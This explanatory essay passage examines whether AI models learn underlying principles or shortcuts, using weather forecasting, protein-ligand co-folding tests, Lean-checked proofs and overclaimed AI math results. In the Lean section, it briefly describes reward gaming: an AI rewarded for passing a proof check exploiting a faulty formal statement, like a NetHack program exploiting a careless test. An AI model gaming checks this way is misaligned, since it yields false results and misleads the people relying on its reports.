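The researchers attribute both results to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. Pangu-Weather also has a version that advances one hour at a time and captures more of the fast changes. Its error growth is closer to that of a physics-based model, but its forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Part of that loss may come from needing 24 steps per day instead of one, which gives errors more chances to build up.

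If this explanation is right, a model can forecast better partly because it imitates the atmosphere less faithfully. Such a model would still be the better choice for deciding whether to evacuate a town, but a scientist who used it to study how far ahead weather can be predicted in principle would probably get the wrong answer.

### Altered binding sites in proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models take a protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule and predict how the two fit together.

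In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested four of these models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. One test used the enzyme CDK2, which has a pocket for ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers altered the amino acids lining the pocket in three ways:

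- They replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place.
- They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills much of the pocket.
- They replaced each with an amino acid of very different shape and chemistry.

A model that followed the physics should have moved the ATP or become much less confident. The four models mostly kept placing it in or near the original pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. They had evidently learned where ATP usually sits in proteins like CDK2, and relied on this even after the reasons for ATP to sit there were gone.

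The glycine test is open to an objection. A co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere and cannot output "these two don't bind", much as the image classifiers that Firestone discusses had to choose from a fixed list of labels. With the contacts gone, the old pocket may still be a reasonable guess. The phenylalanine test is more convincing because two atoms can't occupy the same space wherever the molecule ends up, so a prediction with overlapping atoms can be recognised as wrong without a laboratory experiment.

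Despite these failures, the models can still be useful for natural proteins, where the usual position is generally right. The failures matter more in drug design, where chemists often want to know what happens when a mutation changes a pocket. All four models date from 2024, and their successors might do better on the same test.

### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the previous ones. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, whether a person, a neural network or chance produced it. Hurricane forecasts can't be checked with this certainty when they are issued.

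People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. If someone accidentally defines a class of numbers that contains no numbers, any statement about all members of that class is trivially true, and Lean will accept it. An AI system rewarded for passing Lean's check could exploit such a mistake, much as the NetHack program exploited a careless test for reaching the Oracle.

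On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science by an internal version of its Astra model. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that, according to the company, each has a manuscript, a walkthrough of the reasoning and a Lean certificate. Other mathematicians can rerun the certificates, so they don't have to take the company's word that the theorems are true. A human reader can easily miss a sign error in a long manuscript, but Lean would catch one in any formalised step.

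### What a correct proof says about its source

A program with no mathematical skill could in principle prove every provable theorem by listing all possible strings of symbols and running the proof checker on each. Such a program resembles Block's lookup machine, and Shieber's arithmetic rules it out in practice. With 30 options at each step, there are about 10^148 possible proofs of 100 steps. A program that finds a long proof on a real computer must either choose its steps well or have got the proof from somewhere else.

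The second possibility occurred in 2025, when an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that the model had found existing papers that solved them. The owner of the website that listed the problems as open had meant only that he knew of no solution. The solutions were sound and finding them was useful, but they were evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at proving theorems.

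OpenAI's August results led to a dispute over credit, which Scientific American covered in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). Such a dispute affects how much credit the model deserves, but not whether a theorem is true.

Predicting whether a model will solve the next problem requires knowing about its failures as well as its correct proofs. Suppose a company tries a model once on each of 4,000 open problems and publishes the 400 correct proofs it gets. The model solved 10% of the problems, so its chance of solving another from the same source is probably between 9.1% and 10.9%, allowing for sampling error. Someone who saw only the 400 proofs could easily guess a much higher figure. More attempts per problem might also raise the model's chance of success.

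The average can hide large differences between fields. If half the problems were in combinatorics and half in geometry, the model could have solved 19% of the first group and 1% of the second and still reached the total of 400. A geometer who relied on the 10% average would then overestimate its success rate in geometry tenfold.

Stronger claims therefore need more evidence. One check of a proof can establish that a theorem is true. Estimating the chance of another success takes a full record of attempts on similar problems. To conclude that the model has a general ability to prove theorems, researchers also need to see it succeed on problems that differ from those in ways chosen to expose a shortcut. For example, they could remove every paper that uses some proof technique from a model's training data, then see whether the model can solve problems that need it. This would be like removing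 the strongest storms from a weather model's training data, but it would take far more work, because traces of a well-known technique also turn up in textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts.
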